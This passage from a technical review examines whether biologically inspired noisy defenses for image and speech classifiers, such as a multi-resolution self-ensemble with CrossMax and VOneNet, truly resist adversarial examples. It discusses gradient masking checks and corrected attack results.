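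Nayebi and Ganguli had offered another reason for the robustness. Saturated networks have heavy-tailed weights, with many near zero and a few very large, as do synapses in the brain. For a linear classifier that compares an image with two perpendicular templates w₁ and w₂, they calculated the smallest budget that can turn the first template into an example of the second class:

ε_min = (sum of the squared components of w₁) / (sum of the absolute components of w₂ − w₁)

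Heavy tails make the denominator small relative to the numerator. In simulations with 20,000 components, they raised this threshold by almost 40% relative to the typical brightness of the image. The calculation does not depend on gradients, so Brendel and Bethge's result does not refute it. But their saturated networks had similarly heavy-tailed weights and still lost almost all their accuracy, so any protection from the weights was too small to matter there.

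### An ensemble based on eye movements

The defense in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) was inspired by microsaccades, the small involuntary movements the eye makes when a person looks at an object. Even the smallest microsaccades move the image on the retina by at least the width of the finest detail the eye can resolve. The usual explanation is that they keep the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that they also make vision more robust, because the brain classifies a stream of slightly different views instead of a single frame.

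Their defense makes four copies of each CIFAR image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels per side. It enlarges them all to the same size and stacks them into one input with 12 color channels instead of three. Every copy undergoes random changes:

- noise in the pixels, both at the reduced resolution and after enlargement
- a shift of up to three pixels in each direction
- a small change in contrast
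- a small shift between color and gray

The pixel noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 25 or 51 brightness levels, while the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 levels. All of this randomness is in the input, and unlike Poisson-like noise, it does not depend on how active a unit is.

The rest of the defense is deterministic. Fort and Lakshminarayanan noticed that an attack on a network's final layer leaves many earlier layers largely unaffected. They trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations and combined the predictions using CrossMax, a rule they invented to prevent one very confident layer from deciding the outcome. They call the result a self-ensemble.

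Suppose three layers score an image of a cat, and an attacker has fooled only the third:

| Layer | Scores for cat and dog | After subtracting the layer's highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 1 | 0 and −4 |
| 2 | 4 and 2 | 0 and −2 |
| 3 (fooled) | 0 and 20 | −20 and 0 |

The average score is 3 for cat and 7.7 for dog, so averaging picks dog, as the attacker wanted. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, as shown in the last column. It then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class, which here is zero for both. Finally, it takes the median for each class, or another fixed rank such as the third highest. The medians are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so the answer is still cat.

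The same rule distorts the gradient. Cat's median of 0 is a maximum minus itself, so its gradient is zero. Dog's median of −2 comes from layer 2 alone. An attacker who follows the gradient therefore learns only about layer 2. A step that makes layer 2 favor dog may undo the change that fooled layer 3, and after a few steps a different layer may supply the median. Fort and Lakshminarayanan described this effect as an advantage of the method.

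They measured robust accuracy at 8/255 with the version of AutoAttack for randomized models:

| Version | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution network alone | 89.2% | 41.4% | 65.7% | 25.0% |
| Self-ensemble of its layers | 87.1% | 53.1% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Three self-ensembles combined | 90.2% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 48.2% |
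| Three self-ensembles, with adversarial training | 87.0% | 78.1% | 61.2% | 51.3% |

CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The best earlier robust accuracies were 73.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100, both with adversarial training. The new defense was close to the CIFAR-10 record and above the CIFAR-100 record without adversarial training.

The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images, so chance could shift the 71.9% by about eight points either way. The scoring also seems to have favored the defense. For the multi-resolution network alone, only 21.9% of the images were still counted as correct after the last stage of AutoAttack, but the reported accuracy was 41.4%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe the reported figure as the accuracy when the attacked images are run through the network again, and new noise on that second pass would explain the difference.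 For the three combined self-ensembles, the gap was only about three points.

### Two reasons to trust the ensemble

Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered whether their defense masked gradients. They varied the steps of CrossMax in an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 self-ensemble and found 57.8% robust accuracy with the full rule and 39.1% when a plain average replaced the final ranking step. They argued that accidental gradient masking would have produced a much larger drop. But both versions had the same random, multi-resolution input and faced the same kind of attack. If that attack was too weak for the input stage, both figures were too high, and the comparison could not have revealed it. The drop of almost 19 points could also mean that the ranking step hides part of the gradient.

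Fort and Lakshminarayanan also based an argument on how attacks look. Attacks on ordinary networks usually look like random noise, but when they let an attack on their network change pixels by up to 128/255, it turned a pear into two apples and put snow on a cloud to make a mountain. They proposed that a network whose adversarial examples make sense to people will also be robust. Another experiment in the same paper weakens this inference. They attacked undefended image classifiers, building each change from several resolutions with random shifts and noise during the search, and these attacks also produced recognizable pictures. An interpretable result can therefore come from the way the attacker searches, even if the network is easy to fool.

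### The attack and its error

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that both the randomness and CrossMax masked the gradients. With an attack adapted to the defense, they lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The team later included Croce and Hein, who designed AutoAttack.

Those are the corrected results. The first version of the paper reported accuracy near zero, but its attack had exceeded the perturbation limit of 8/255. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds and measured the limit in each round from the previous round's altered image instead of the original. In Fort's reproduction, the largest change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after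 four. After 20 rounds, it could reach 160/255. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake in December 2024, and the team published the corrected figures the following February.

Fort also objected that Zhang and colleagues had attacked a weak demonstration version of the defense. With an ensemble of all 54 layers and a correct budget, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. This is higher than 14%, but for a different model. Unless the true figure is far above 20%, it is also less than half of the 48% in the original paper and well below the 42.7% of the best earlier adversarially trained network. The two sides disagree about how robust the defense is, but both sets of figures suggest that AutoAttack had greatly overestimated its robustness.

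Fort also argued that some successful attacks may not be errors, because the attack may have changed what the picture shows. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience two attacked images with a short list of possible labels. Most people agreed with the network that an altered house was a road and that an altered sea was a mountain. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so a change of 8/255 may occasionally have this effect. But two images and a short list of labels are not enough to establish how often. The same objection would also apply to every other defense tested at 8/255, so it would not explain why this one lost so much more accuracy than AutoAttack had indicated.

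### Checking for misleading gradients

Both defenses had looked robust against attacks common at the time. Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist in 2019 to catch such cases before publication. They warn that a useless defense might pass every check and a good one might fail some. Four of the checks are directly relevant to hidden gradients.

**Accuracy should fall to zero, or to chance, at large budgets.** With a budget of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform gray square, so the network can only guess. An attack with no limit should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class.

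The saturated networks failed this check in the original paper. Adam ran for 30 million steps with no fixed limit on the total change, but still could not turn certain images of a 3 into a 7. Yet when Nayebi and Ganguli gradually blended images of a 3 into images of a 7, the network's answer switched along the way. The images that the attack failed to find therefore existed, and could be reached along a straight line between two digits. This suggests that the attacks failed because of a bad gradient, although Nayebi and Ganguli treated the failures as evidence of robustness.

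The ensemble seems to pass the large-budget test. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's large-budget attacks worked in the examples they showed, including a bicycle that became a snake at 64/255. The faulty first attack by Zhang and colleagues was accidentally another such test, and it brought accuracy close to zero with changes of up to 160/255. But even if following the gradients leads to a misclassification at a large budget, it may still miss the adversarial examples within 8/255.

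**More steps should strengthen an attack until it converges.** Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether accuracy falls further. For perturbations of 8/255, they expect most attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although some defenses have required a million.

This check can give the wrong answer for a saturated network. If the gradient is exactly zero, PGD stays at its starting point, so doubling the steps changes nothing, just as if the attack had converged. Plotting the loss at each step would reveal the problem, because the loss would be flat from the start instead of rising and then leveling off.

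Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the ensemble with AutoAttack's default settings, and the later attack showed that these had not come close to finding the worst permitted change. The faulty attack would have passed this check easily, but its additional rounds helped only because they also enlarged the budget. An evaluator should therefore also measure the distance between the final image and the original, which is how Fort found the error.

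**Attacks that use gradients should work at least as well as attacks that don't.** Carlini and colleagues advise checking this image by image. They also recommend trying adversarial examples transferred from a similar network, which should work less well than a direct attack.

Brendel and Bethge's low-gain network was similar enough to the saturated sigmoid network to serve, in effect, as a transfer check. The saturated network failed it, with 1.7% accuracy on the low-gain network's adversarial examples, compared with 96.6% under direct attack. Some gradient-free attacks might have missed the problem, because many of them make small random changes and measure the network's confidence, which hardly changes when the output is saturated. An attack that uses only the final label and starts from an image of another class would not depend on that confidence.

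Fort and Lakshminarayanan computed the ensemble's final scores with the version of AutoAttack for randomized models, which uses two gradient attacks and leaves out the gradient-free Square Attack. During development they used the standard version, which includes Square Attack, and they describe the randomized version as stronger against their models. That result is expected but proves little, because randomness commonly makes gradient-free attacks fail too, as Carlini and colleagues note.

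Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, tested how well these checks work on CIFAR-10 networks without noise. The gradient-free attack was SPSA, which estimates a slope from the network's response to random changes. The table gives accuracy at 8/255, except in the column for unlimited PGD:

| Network | FGSM | PGD, 25 steps | SPSA | Unlimited PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
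| Adversarial training with PGD at 8/255 | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM at 16/255 | 77.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary training with clipped gradients | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation, a published defense | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter, a published defense | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 0% | 39.0% |

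Gomes counts four of the five networks, all but the first, as masking their gradients. Unlimited PGD revealed the masking in only one of them. SPSA beat PGD on the two published defenses by half a point, too little to notice, and did worse than PGD on the other two. The clearest sign of masking was the gap between FGSM and AutoAttack, which was 7.5 points for the first network and between 32.5 and 77 points for the others. Gomes argues that gradient masking is a matter of degree, which pass-or-fail checks cannot measure.

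**The attack should succeed once the randomness is fixed.** Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the noise first, as Liu and Wei did, and gradually restoring it once the attack succeeds. If the attack fails even against a single known draw of the noise, they think it is probably not working correctly.

A saturated network has no randomness, so its misleading gradients must have another cause. Part of the ensemble's problem may also have a cause other than randomness. Zhang and colleagues examined the ensemble's loss around an image with the randomness on, with one draw held fixed, and averaged over draws. Fixing a draw removes the variation between passes, but neither that nor averaging with EOT stops CrossMax from selecting which layers enter the gradient. The original figures already came from an attack with averaged gradients, so too little averaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

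*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann et al., 2022) proposes another test, which checks the attack itself. The evaluator plants an adversarial example in a near-copy of the defense and runs the original attack on the copy. Because an adversarial example is known to exist, any failure to find one must come from the attack. When Zhang and colleagues applied this test to the ensemble, the attack found only 60% of the planted examples. An attack that misses so many cannot support a claim that the unmodified network has few adversarial examples.

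## VOneNet on ImageNet: Poisson-like noise behind a model of visual cortex

A VOneNet replaces the first layer of an ordinary image classifier with a noisy model of V1. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) trace the design to the finding that adversarial training made networks' internal responses more similar to those of primate V1. VOneNet's designers instead built V1-like responses into a network and found that small perturbations fooled it less often, even without adversarial training. An attacker can differentiate through the whole network, and the V1 model does not saturate, so the most likely source of misleading gradients is the noise.

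### The VOneBlock, step by step

The main tests used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a VOneNet built on ResNet50, a standard 50-layer classifier. The V1 model, called the VOneBlock, filters the image, passes the results through two types of model cell, and adds noise.

The filters are Gabor filters, which are patches of parallel light and dark stripes that fade toward the edges. Each one gives the pixel at position (x, y) the weight

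g(x, y) = exp(−x′²/2σ₁² − y′²/2σ₂²) · cos(2πf·x′ + φ)

Here x′ and y′ are the pixel's distances from the filter's center, measured across and along the stripes. The stripes have frequency f and phase φ, and σ₁ and σ₂ set the size of the patch. The VOneBlock's designers drew the orientations, frequencies and sizes at random from distributions measured in primate V1 and then fixed them, whereas an ordinary network learns its filters during training. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) report in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* that in the original version, the image covers 8 degrees of the visual field and the filters range from 0.5 to 5.6 cycles per degree. On an image 224 pixels wide, the stripes therefore repeat every 5 to 56 pixels.

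The filter outputs go to 256 channels of simple cells and 256 channels of complex cells, named after two types of neuron in V1. A simple cell passes on its filter's output if it is positive and gives zero otherwise. A complex cell uses two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, squares their outputs, adds them and takes the square root. Suppose a striped pattern matches a cell's orientation and frequency but is shifted by an angle θ. If the filter's largest possible output is A, the two cells give

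simple cell: max(0, A·cos θ)

complex cell: √(A²·cos²θ + A²·sin²θ) = A

The simple cell's response depends on exactly where the stripes fall, while the complex cell's does not.

The VOneBlock then adds noise to every unit. A trained layer reduces the 512 channels to the 64 that the rest of ResNet50 takes as input. The remaining layers are trained as usual, and the noise stays on both during training and when the finished network classifies images. Each channel has one unit for every block of 4 × 4 pixels, so a VOneBlock has 56 × 56 × 512, or about 1.6 million, noisy units.

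### How much noise each unit receives

Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, give the formula for the noise as

z̃ = z + N(0, |az + b|)/a, with a = 0.35 and b = 0.07

where N(0, v) is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v. The expression az + b converts an activation into the number of spikes that a V1 neuron would fire on average in 25 milliseconds. The noise has a variance equal to that number, as in a Poisson process, and dividing by a converts it back into units of activation. Its standard deviation is therefore √|az + b|/a:

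| Activation z | Average spikes in 25 ms | Standard deviation of the noise | Activation divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1.85 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 5.40 | 1.85 |
| 100 | 35.07 | 16.9 | 5.9 |

In VOneNet, a unit at z = 0 still has noise with a standard deviation of 0.76, because b represents the spikes that a neuron fires spontaneously. It would have no noise under the simplest Poisson-like model, where the variance is |z|. At z = 1, the standard deviation of the noise is almost twice the unit's activation.

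The constant b also makes the attacker's task easier. Writing the noise as √(az + b) · ξ/a, where ξ is a standard normal draw, and differentiating gives

dz̃/dz = 1 + ξ / (2√(az + b))

With the simplest noise, the random part of this factor grows without limit as the activation approaches zero, but with b = 0.07 its standard deviation never exceeds 1.9. A single draw reverses the sign of the factor about 30% of the time for a unit just above zero, and the average of eight draws does so about 7% of the time. At z = 1, these rates are 10% and about 0.01%. An attacker can therefore remove most of this particular disturbance by averaging over a few draws.

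Counting a modeled neuron's spikes over a longer window makes the noise smaller relative to the signal. Piper and colleagues counted over 50 milliseconds instead of 25 in their own version of the VOneBlock, which doubles the average count but raises its standard deviation only by a factor of 1.4. They scaled the units to an average of 0.655 spikes per window. A Poisson count with that average has a standard deviation of 0.81, so even over 50 milliseconds the noise in a typical unit is larger than its signal.

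Even with such heavy noise, a small change to the image can become detectable when later layers combine many units, because each unit's noise is independent. Suppose a perturbation raises the activation of 1.6 million nearly silent units by 0.001 each, which is less than a seven-hundredth of the noise in any one of them. The sum over all units rises by 1,600, while the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only about 960. If the perturbation raises each activation by 0.01 instead, the sum rises by about 17 standard deviations, and the noise no longer hides the change. No real perturbation is this uniform, and no real layer weights all units equally, but the example suggests that independent noise can protect a large network only against very small perturbations.

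### The attack and the accuracy that survived it

Dapello and colleagues used PGD to attack VOneResNet50, the ResNet50 version of VOneNet, on 5,000 ImageNet pictures. They took 64 steps of size ε/8 and averaged the gradient over eight noise draws at each step, for a total of 512 gradients per image. Together, the steps could move a pixel across its permitted range four times. If a pixel's gradient has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1 across draws, averaging eight draws gives the right direction about 71% of the time. The pixel would then settle at an average of about 92% of the maximum allowed change, so the attack left only a little room for improvement.

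They presented their results as curves. Piper and colleagues published figures for a similar attack, with 64 steps of size ε/32 and 10 draws per step, also on 5,000 images. Their VOneResNet50 had slightly finer filters than the original as well as the longer spike window. The figures are averages over three trained copies of each network:

| Perturbation budget | ResNet50 | VOneResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
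| 0 (clean accuracy) | 75.4% | 72.9% |
| 1/1020 | 23.4% | 62.6% |
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 30.4% |
| 4/255 | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| 16/255 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The VOneBlock lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points but raised robust accuracy by 39 points at 1/1020 and by 30 points at 1/255. The gain almost disappeared at 4/255.

These budgets are very small. 1/255 is one brightness step per pixel, and 1/1020 is a quarter of a step. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so saving a picture altered by a quarter step would round every pixel back to its original value and erase the attack. ResNet50 lost 52 points of accuracy to changes of that size, so the result at 1/1020 is still informative about the network. But it has little bearing on security, because an attacker who works with real picture files can always use at least one full step.

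VOneResNet50 also did better than ResNet50 when the attack was limited by the overall size of the perturbation (its Euclidean length) instead of the change to each pixel. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a limit of 0.6, VOneResNet50 was 42.3% accurate, compared with 1.8% for ResNet50. At a limit of 2.4, VOneResNet50's accuracy fell to 4.2%.

### What the checks rule out

Dapello and colleagues checked whether their attack had found useful gradients. Accuracy fell smoothly from near its clean level to 0% as the attack's budget grew. One step of PGD lowered accuracy more than a random change of the same size, and many steps generally lowered it more than one. Using more random starting points made no significant difference, and neither did averaging over more than eight draws.

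These results rule out the vanished gradients that Brendel and Bethge found in saturated networks, and make it unlikely that the attack averaged gradients over too few draws. That second inference is safer for VOneNet than for stochastic activation pruning, because averaging over enough draws gives the correct gradient for Poisson-like noise. If accuracy stops falling after eight draws, little sampling error probably remains.

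Piper and colleagues ran similar checks on 500 images at 1/255. Accuracy fell only marginally when they went from 10 draws per step to 64, and adding steps beyond about 32 did not lower it further. The second result is weaker than it looks, because they made each step smaller as they added more, keeping the combined length at twice the budget. The test showed that finer steps did not help, but not whether a longer attack would. Total length matters when gradients are noisy. At ε/32 per step, a pixel that starts from the clean image needs 32 net steps to reach the edge of the budget. With 10 draws per step, the pixel in the earlier example would make only about 30 net steps out of 64. Dapello and colleagues' larger steps left much more room to make up for steps in the wrong direction.

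All these checks concern attacks that climb the average loss from a point near the original image. Such attacks can miss adversarial examples even when their gradients are exact. Neither ImageNet attack averaged gradients over nearby images, as Eustratiadis and colleagues did. Neither was gradient-free or used frozen noise, though Carlini and colleagues recommend both checks. The fall to 0% at large budgets is reassuring but not decisive, since the multi-resolution ensemble also seemed to pass that test.

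A different attack might therefore lower the 30.4% at 1/255 considerably. But hidden gradients are unlikely to explain the entire gain, because the noise in the gradient averages out quickly, and Dapello and colleagues report that a VOneNet trained with noise keeps some of its robustness when the noise is off during the attack.

### Gaussian noise in place of Poisson-like noise

Dapello and colleagues trained a second VOneResNet50 with plain Gaussian noise to test whether the link between activation and noise matters. Every unit received noise with the same standard deviation, however active it was. They set this standard deviation to the average activation of all the VOneBlock's units on a reference set of natural images.

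Under the same attack, the Gaussian version was only marginally less robust than the original. Dapello and colleagues concluded that a VOneNet does not need Poisson-like noise to resist adversarial examples. This makes the defense simpler to build, because one number replaces a formula fitted to monkey neurons. It also weakens the biological argument, because the Poisson-like character that distinguishes cortical noise contributed very little to robustness.

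Setting the noise equal to the average activation fixes the signal-to-noise ratio at one but doesn't ensure that the two networks receive the same total amount of noise. The Poisson-like version might have been slightly more robust because it was noisier, or because it distributed its noise differently. Su and Kempe later found a much larger difference between the two kinds of noise on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255 and with weaker Gaussian noise.

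The filters before the noise seem to matter more than its exact distribution. Dapello and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which noise protected a network less after ordinary learned filters than after the VOneBlock's fixed ones. This may be because a network can make learned filters stronger. If all its filters become 100 times stronger, the activations grow by a factor of 100 but Poisson-like noise grows only by about 10, so the signal-to-noise ratio rises about tenfold. Constant Gaussian noise would not grow at all. Fixed filters prevent this, so training has to adapt the later layers to the noise instead.

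### VOneNet and adversarial training

Dapello and colleagues also attacked a ResNet50 that had undergone adversarial training at 4/255. Perturbations distorted its internal representations less than those of either VOneNet. Piper and colleagues compared the same kinds of network by averaging robust accuracy over 12 attacks, with four budgets for each of three ways to measure the size of a perturbation:

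| Network | Clean accuracy | Average over 12 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 8.3% |
| VOneResNet50 | 72.9% | 26.1% |
| ResNet50 with adversarial training | 62.4% | 31.3% |

On average, VOneResNet50 appears to achieve most of the benefit of adversarial training while losing much less clean accuracy, 2.5 points instead of 13, but the two networks differ in which attacks they resist. VOneResNet50's accuracy averaged about 64% against the three weakest attacks and less than 2% against the six strongest. The adversarially trained network classified only 62.4% of clean images correctly, so it could hardly have beaten VOneResNet50 against the weakest attacks, and its higher average must come from stronger ones.

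Su and Kempe made a related criticism of the original comparison between VOneNet and adversarial training, which they say used attacks at one sixteenth of the standard strength. The attack budget was 1/1020, while the robust ResNet50 was trained with a budget of 4/255. At such a small budget, a network with high clean accuracy and modest robustness can match a much more robust network that makes more mistakes on clean images. The ranking therefore depends on the budget, and VOneNet ranks higher only when perturbations are too small to matter to an attacker.

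### Later models with and without noise

Some later V1 models leave the noise out. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, removed it to study the filters alone. They built one VOneNet whose filters followed the distributions measured in V1 and another whose filters covered the same range evenly. They trained both on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and tested them on images with common corruptions such as blur, fog and random noise. On these images, the first network was 7.85% more accurate in relative terms than an ordinary network. The second was 8.72% less accurate than the first.

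A year later, *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2024) placed a model of the retina in front of the VOneBlock, again without noise. The resulting network was 18.1% more accurate on corrupted images than an ordinary ResNet18, compared with 10.3% for the VOneBlock alone. Neither paper tested adversarial attacks. The filters evidently help with common corruptions even without noise, but not with attacks, since Su and Kempe found no robustness on CIFAR-10 when they switched the noise off and retrained the network.

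Piper and colleagues suggested adding separate noise at each stage of the visual system, and did so in their 2025 paper. Their EVNet adds a stage before the VOneBlock to model the retina and the lateral geniculate nucleus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. This stage and the VOneBlock each add their own noise. The team reduced the VOneBlock's noise so that the variance at its output would still equal the mean.

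Two of these three papers thus drop the noise and one keeps it. That is not a survey of the field, because Marques and Oliveira are authors of all three, and Marques also worked on the 2021 comparison. The 2025 paper is the most informative about noise because it removed parts of the network one at a time:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 1/1020 | Accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOneResNet50 | 72.9% | 62.6% | 30.4% |
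| EVNet with noise in both stages | 70.5% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| EVNet with noise only in the VOneBlock | 72.6% | 60.5% | 28.2% |
| EVNet without the VOneBlock | 71.6% | 62.2% | 34.3% |

When only the VOneBlock added noise, the extra stage did not improve on VOneResNet50. With noise in both stages, accuracy at 1/255 was 10.6 points higher and clean accuracy 2.1 points lower, although Piper and colleagues had kept the variability of the VOneBlock's output about the same. The network without a V1 model was also more robust at 1/255 than VOneResNet50. In these experiments, where the noise entered the network mattered more than whether the network had a V1 model.

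Early noise may be harder for later layers to average out. The new stage has only four channels, and each of its units feeds many overlapping Gabor filters. A single random fluctuation in that stage therefore affects many V1 units, whereas the VOneBlock's own noise is independent in each unit. Using 64 draws instead of 10 had little effect, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that early noise disturbs the attacker's gradients more. Piper and colleagues did not attack a noise-free EVNet, so we cannot tell from their figures how much the filters contributed and how much the noise did.

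They also tried averaging over several noise draws on clean and corrupted images. Averaging the final scores improved accuracy slightly. Averaging the activations shortly after the noise stage generally reduced accuracy, probably because the later layers had learned to work with noisy input and no longer received it. They did not attack the averaged networks because doing so would have taken too much computation, so these tests don't show whether averaging over many draws would make an EVNet more or less robust to attack.

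The drop in clean accuracy also depends on the classifier that follows the noise. With EfficientNet-B0, a more compact network, the two noisy stages raised accuracy at 1/255 from 2.0% to 31.1% but lowered clean accuracy by 6.7 points. With CORnet-Z, a small network modeled on the visual system, robust accuracy rose from 0.7% to 19.0% and clean accuracy fell by 8.5 points. ResNet50 lost only about five points of clean accuracy. Piper and colleagues suggest that the smaller CORnet-Z has less redundancy and so adapts less well to the altered input.

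## A noisy hearing model and a sweep of noise levels

VOneNet adds its noise after filters designed for images, so its robustness could depend on something specific to vision. Dapello and colleagues therefore also built StochCochResNet50, a speech recognizer with noise in its model of the inner ear. They attacked it with the noise on and with it off, which tests for gradient masking more directly than averaging over more draws. They also varied the noise level in this network and in a small image classifier to find which level gave the highest robust accuracy.

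### From sound wave to noisy cochleagram

StochCochResNet50 takes a two-second clip of speech and classifies the word in the middle as one of 793. Its first stage turns the sound wave into a cochleagram, a map of how strong each frequency is at each moment:

1. A bank of 211 filters splits the sound into frequency bands between 50 Hz and 10 kHz, spaced roughly as in the human ear.
2. The model measures the strength of each band 200 times a second.
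3. It raises each value to the power 0.3, so a tenfold increase in strength only doubles the response.
4. It adds Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ to every value.

A standard ResNet50 processes the noisy cochleagram, which has about 82,000 values, like an image. In VOneNet, the VOneBlock replaced ResNet50's first layer, but Dapello and colleagues kept that layer here because a cochleagram models the ear, not the auditory cortex. As in VOneNet, the filters before the noise are fixed, so training cannot amplify the signal to outweigh the noise.

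The team had no neural recordings to calibrate the noise against, so they tried several levels and chose σ = 0.125, which gave the highest robust accuracy. They compared this network with one that had no noise and an adversarially trained one. All three were trained on speech mixed with background sounds, some of them 10 decibels stronger than the speech. The noise-free network had therefore also been trained on noisy input, but the noise was in the sound itself rather than in the cochleagram.

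Every step of the cochleagram is differentiable, so an attacker can follow the gradient back to the sound wave. Dapello and colleagues used 32 steps of PGD and averaged the gradient over eight noise draws at each step, or 256 gradients per clip. The step size was ε/5, where ε is the largest change allowed to any single sample of the sound wave. They scaled the speech to a typical amplitude of 0.1, so their main limit of ε = 0.001 allowed changes about 40 decibels weaker than the speech. People can often hear successful attacks on audio. The team aimed to compare networks rather than build a secure one. They repeated the test with five sets of 100 clips. With 100 clips, chance typically shifts an accuracy near 50% by about five percentage points.

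### Noise during training but not during the attack

In the most informative test, a network trained with noise was attacked and scored with the noise switched off. At a budget of 0.001, it was considerably more accurate than the network trained without noise. Leaving the noise on raised robust accuracy further, to just below that of the adversarially trained network. Training with noise took about 18 hours, compared with 114 for adversarial training.

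Some of the gain in robustness remains with the noise off, and stochastic gradients cannot explain that part. Without noise, the network gives the same output every time, so one pass gives the attacker the exact gradient of the network that will classify the perturbed input. This network differs from the one trained without noise only in its weights, so the remaining gain must come from what it learned.

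The original VOneNet experiments had a similar result. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs*, averaged accuracy over six attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with two budgets for each of three ways to measure the size of a perturbation:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Average over six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 75.6% | 16.4% |
| ResNet50 trained on stylized images and images with noisy pixels | 74.1% | 17.3% |
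| VOneResNet50 trained and tested without noise | 74.3% | 20.5% |
| VOneResNet50 trained and tested with noise | 71.7% | 51.1% |

VOneResNet50 trained with noise kept more than half of its gain over ResNet50 when the noise was switched off for the attack and scoring, which put its average above about 34%. The filters alone had raised the average by only four points, so most of the remaining gain came from training with noise. Noise in the pixels hardly helped, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found with digits, so it seems to matter that the noise enters after the filters.

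A network without noise can still have misleading gradients, as the saturated networks did. To check for this, VOneNet's designers removed the noise from their noise-trained network and attacked it with a second method. This attack starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary between classes toward the original, so a flat loss around the original image would not stop it. The network's accuracy was nearly the same as under PGD at both 1/1020 and 1/255, which is good evidence that PGD had not missed many adversarial examples.

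The evidence for the hearing model is less complete, because Dapello and colleagues did not report an attack that starts from the class boundary or one that works without gradients. They did vary the number and size of the attack's steps and kept the lowest accuracy they found. More steps made the attack stronger, as expected if the gradient is useful, and the noise-trained network remained more robust than the network without noise. The ranking was the same when they limited the overall size of the perturbation instead of the change to each sample.

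The test may underestimate the benefit of training, because a network trained only on noisy cochleagrams gets an unfamiliar kind of input when the noise is removed. Piper and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they averaged away the noise in a similar network. Part of the further gain with the noise on may therefore come from restoring the training conditions.

### What noise adds at test time

The noise may produce the rest of that further gain either by blurring the attacker's change, which is real protection, or by making the attack weaker than it could be. Dapello, Marques and colleagues attributed VOneNet's additional gain to a less effective attack, but either explanation would make the attack less effective.

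Däubener and Fischer (2022), in *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, worked out the geometry of an attack that uses one set of noise draws to fool a network that will use another. For a linear classifier, they prove that the correct label survives if and only if the perturbation is shorter than

distance to the boundary = margin / (length of the gradient × cos α)

The margin is the difference between the score for the correct label and the score for its rival. The gradient is computed on the noise draws used for scoring, and α is the angle between the attacker's direction and the best direction for those draws. If α is 90 degrees or more, a perturbation in the attacker's direction can never produce the rival label. A large margin or a small gradient helps any network, but only a random network benefits from the angle.

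A rough calculation separates the part of this benefit that an attacker can remove from the part that no attacker can. Suppose the gradient varies around an average of length m, with a total variance of k·m² spread evenly over a large number of pixels. An attacker who averages over S draws and takes one step then needs a perturbation of length

(margin / m) · √(1 + k/S)

With k = 9, and lengths in units of margin / m, this gives:

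| What the attacker uses | Angle to the best direction for the scored draw | Length needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 draw | 84° | 3.16 |
| Average of 8 draws | 77° | 1.46 |
| Average of 64 draws | 73° | 1.07 |
| Exact average | 72° | 1.00 |
| The scored draw itself | 0° | 0.32 |

Däubener and Fischer point out that additional draws strengthen the attack but cannot fully remove the effect of the randomness. The table shows this in the angle, which never falls below 72 degrees. But the length needed falls to 1.00, the same as for a network that averaged its scores over all its noise. The gradient for a single draw points in a different direction from the average gradient, but it is also longer, and the two effects cancel out.

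The drop from 3.16 to 1.00 thus reflects robustness that exists only against a poor attack. The further drop to 0.32 is possible only if the attacker knows the noise draw, as in a test with frozen noise.

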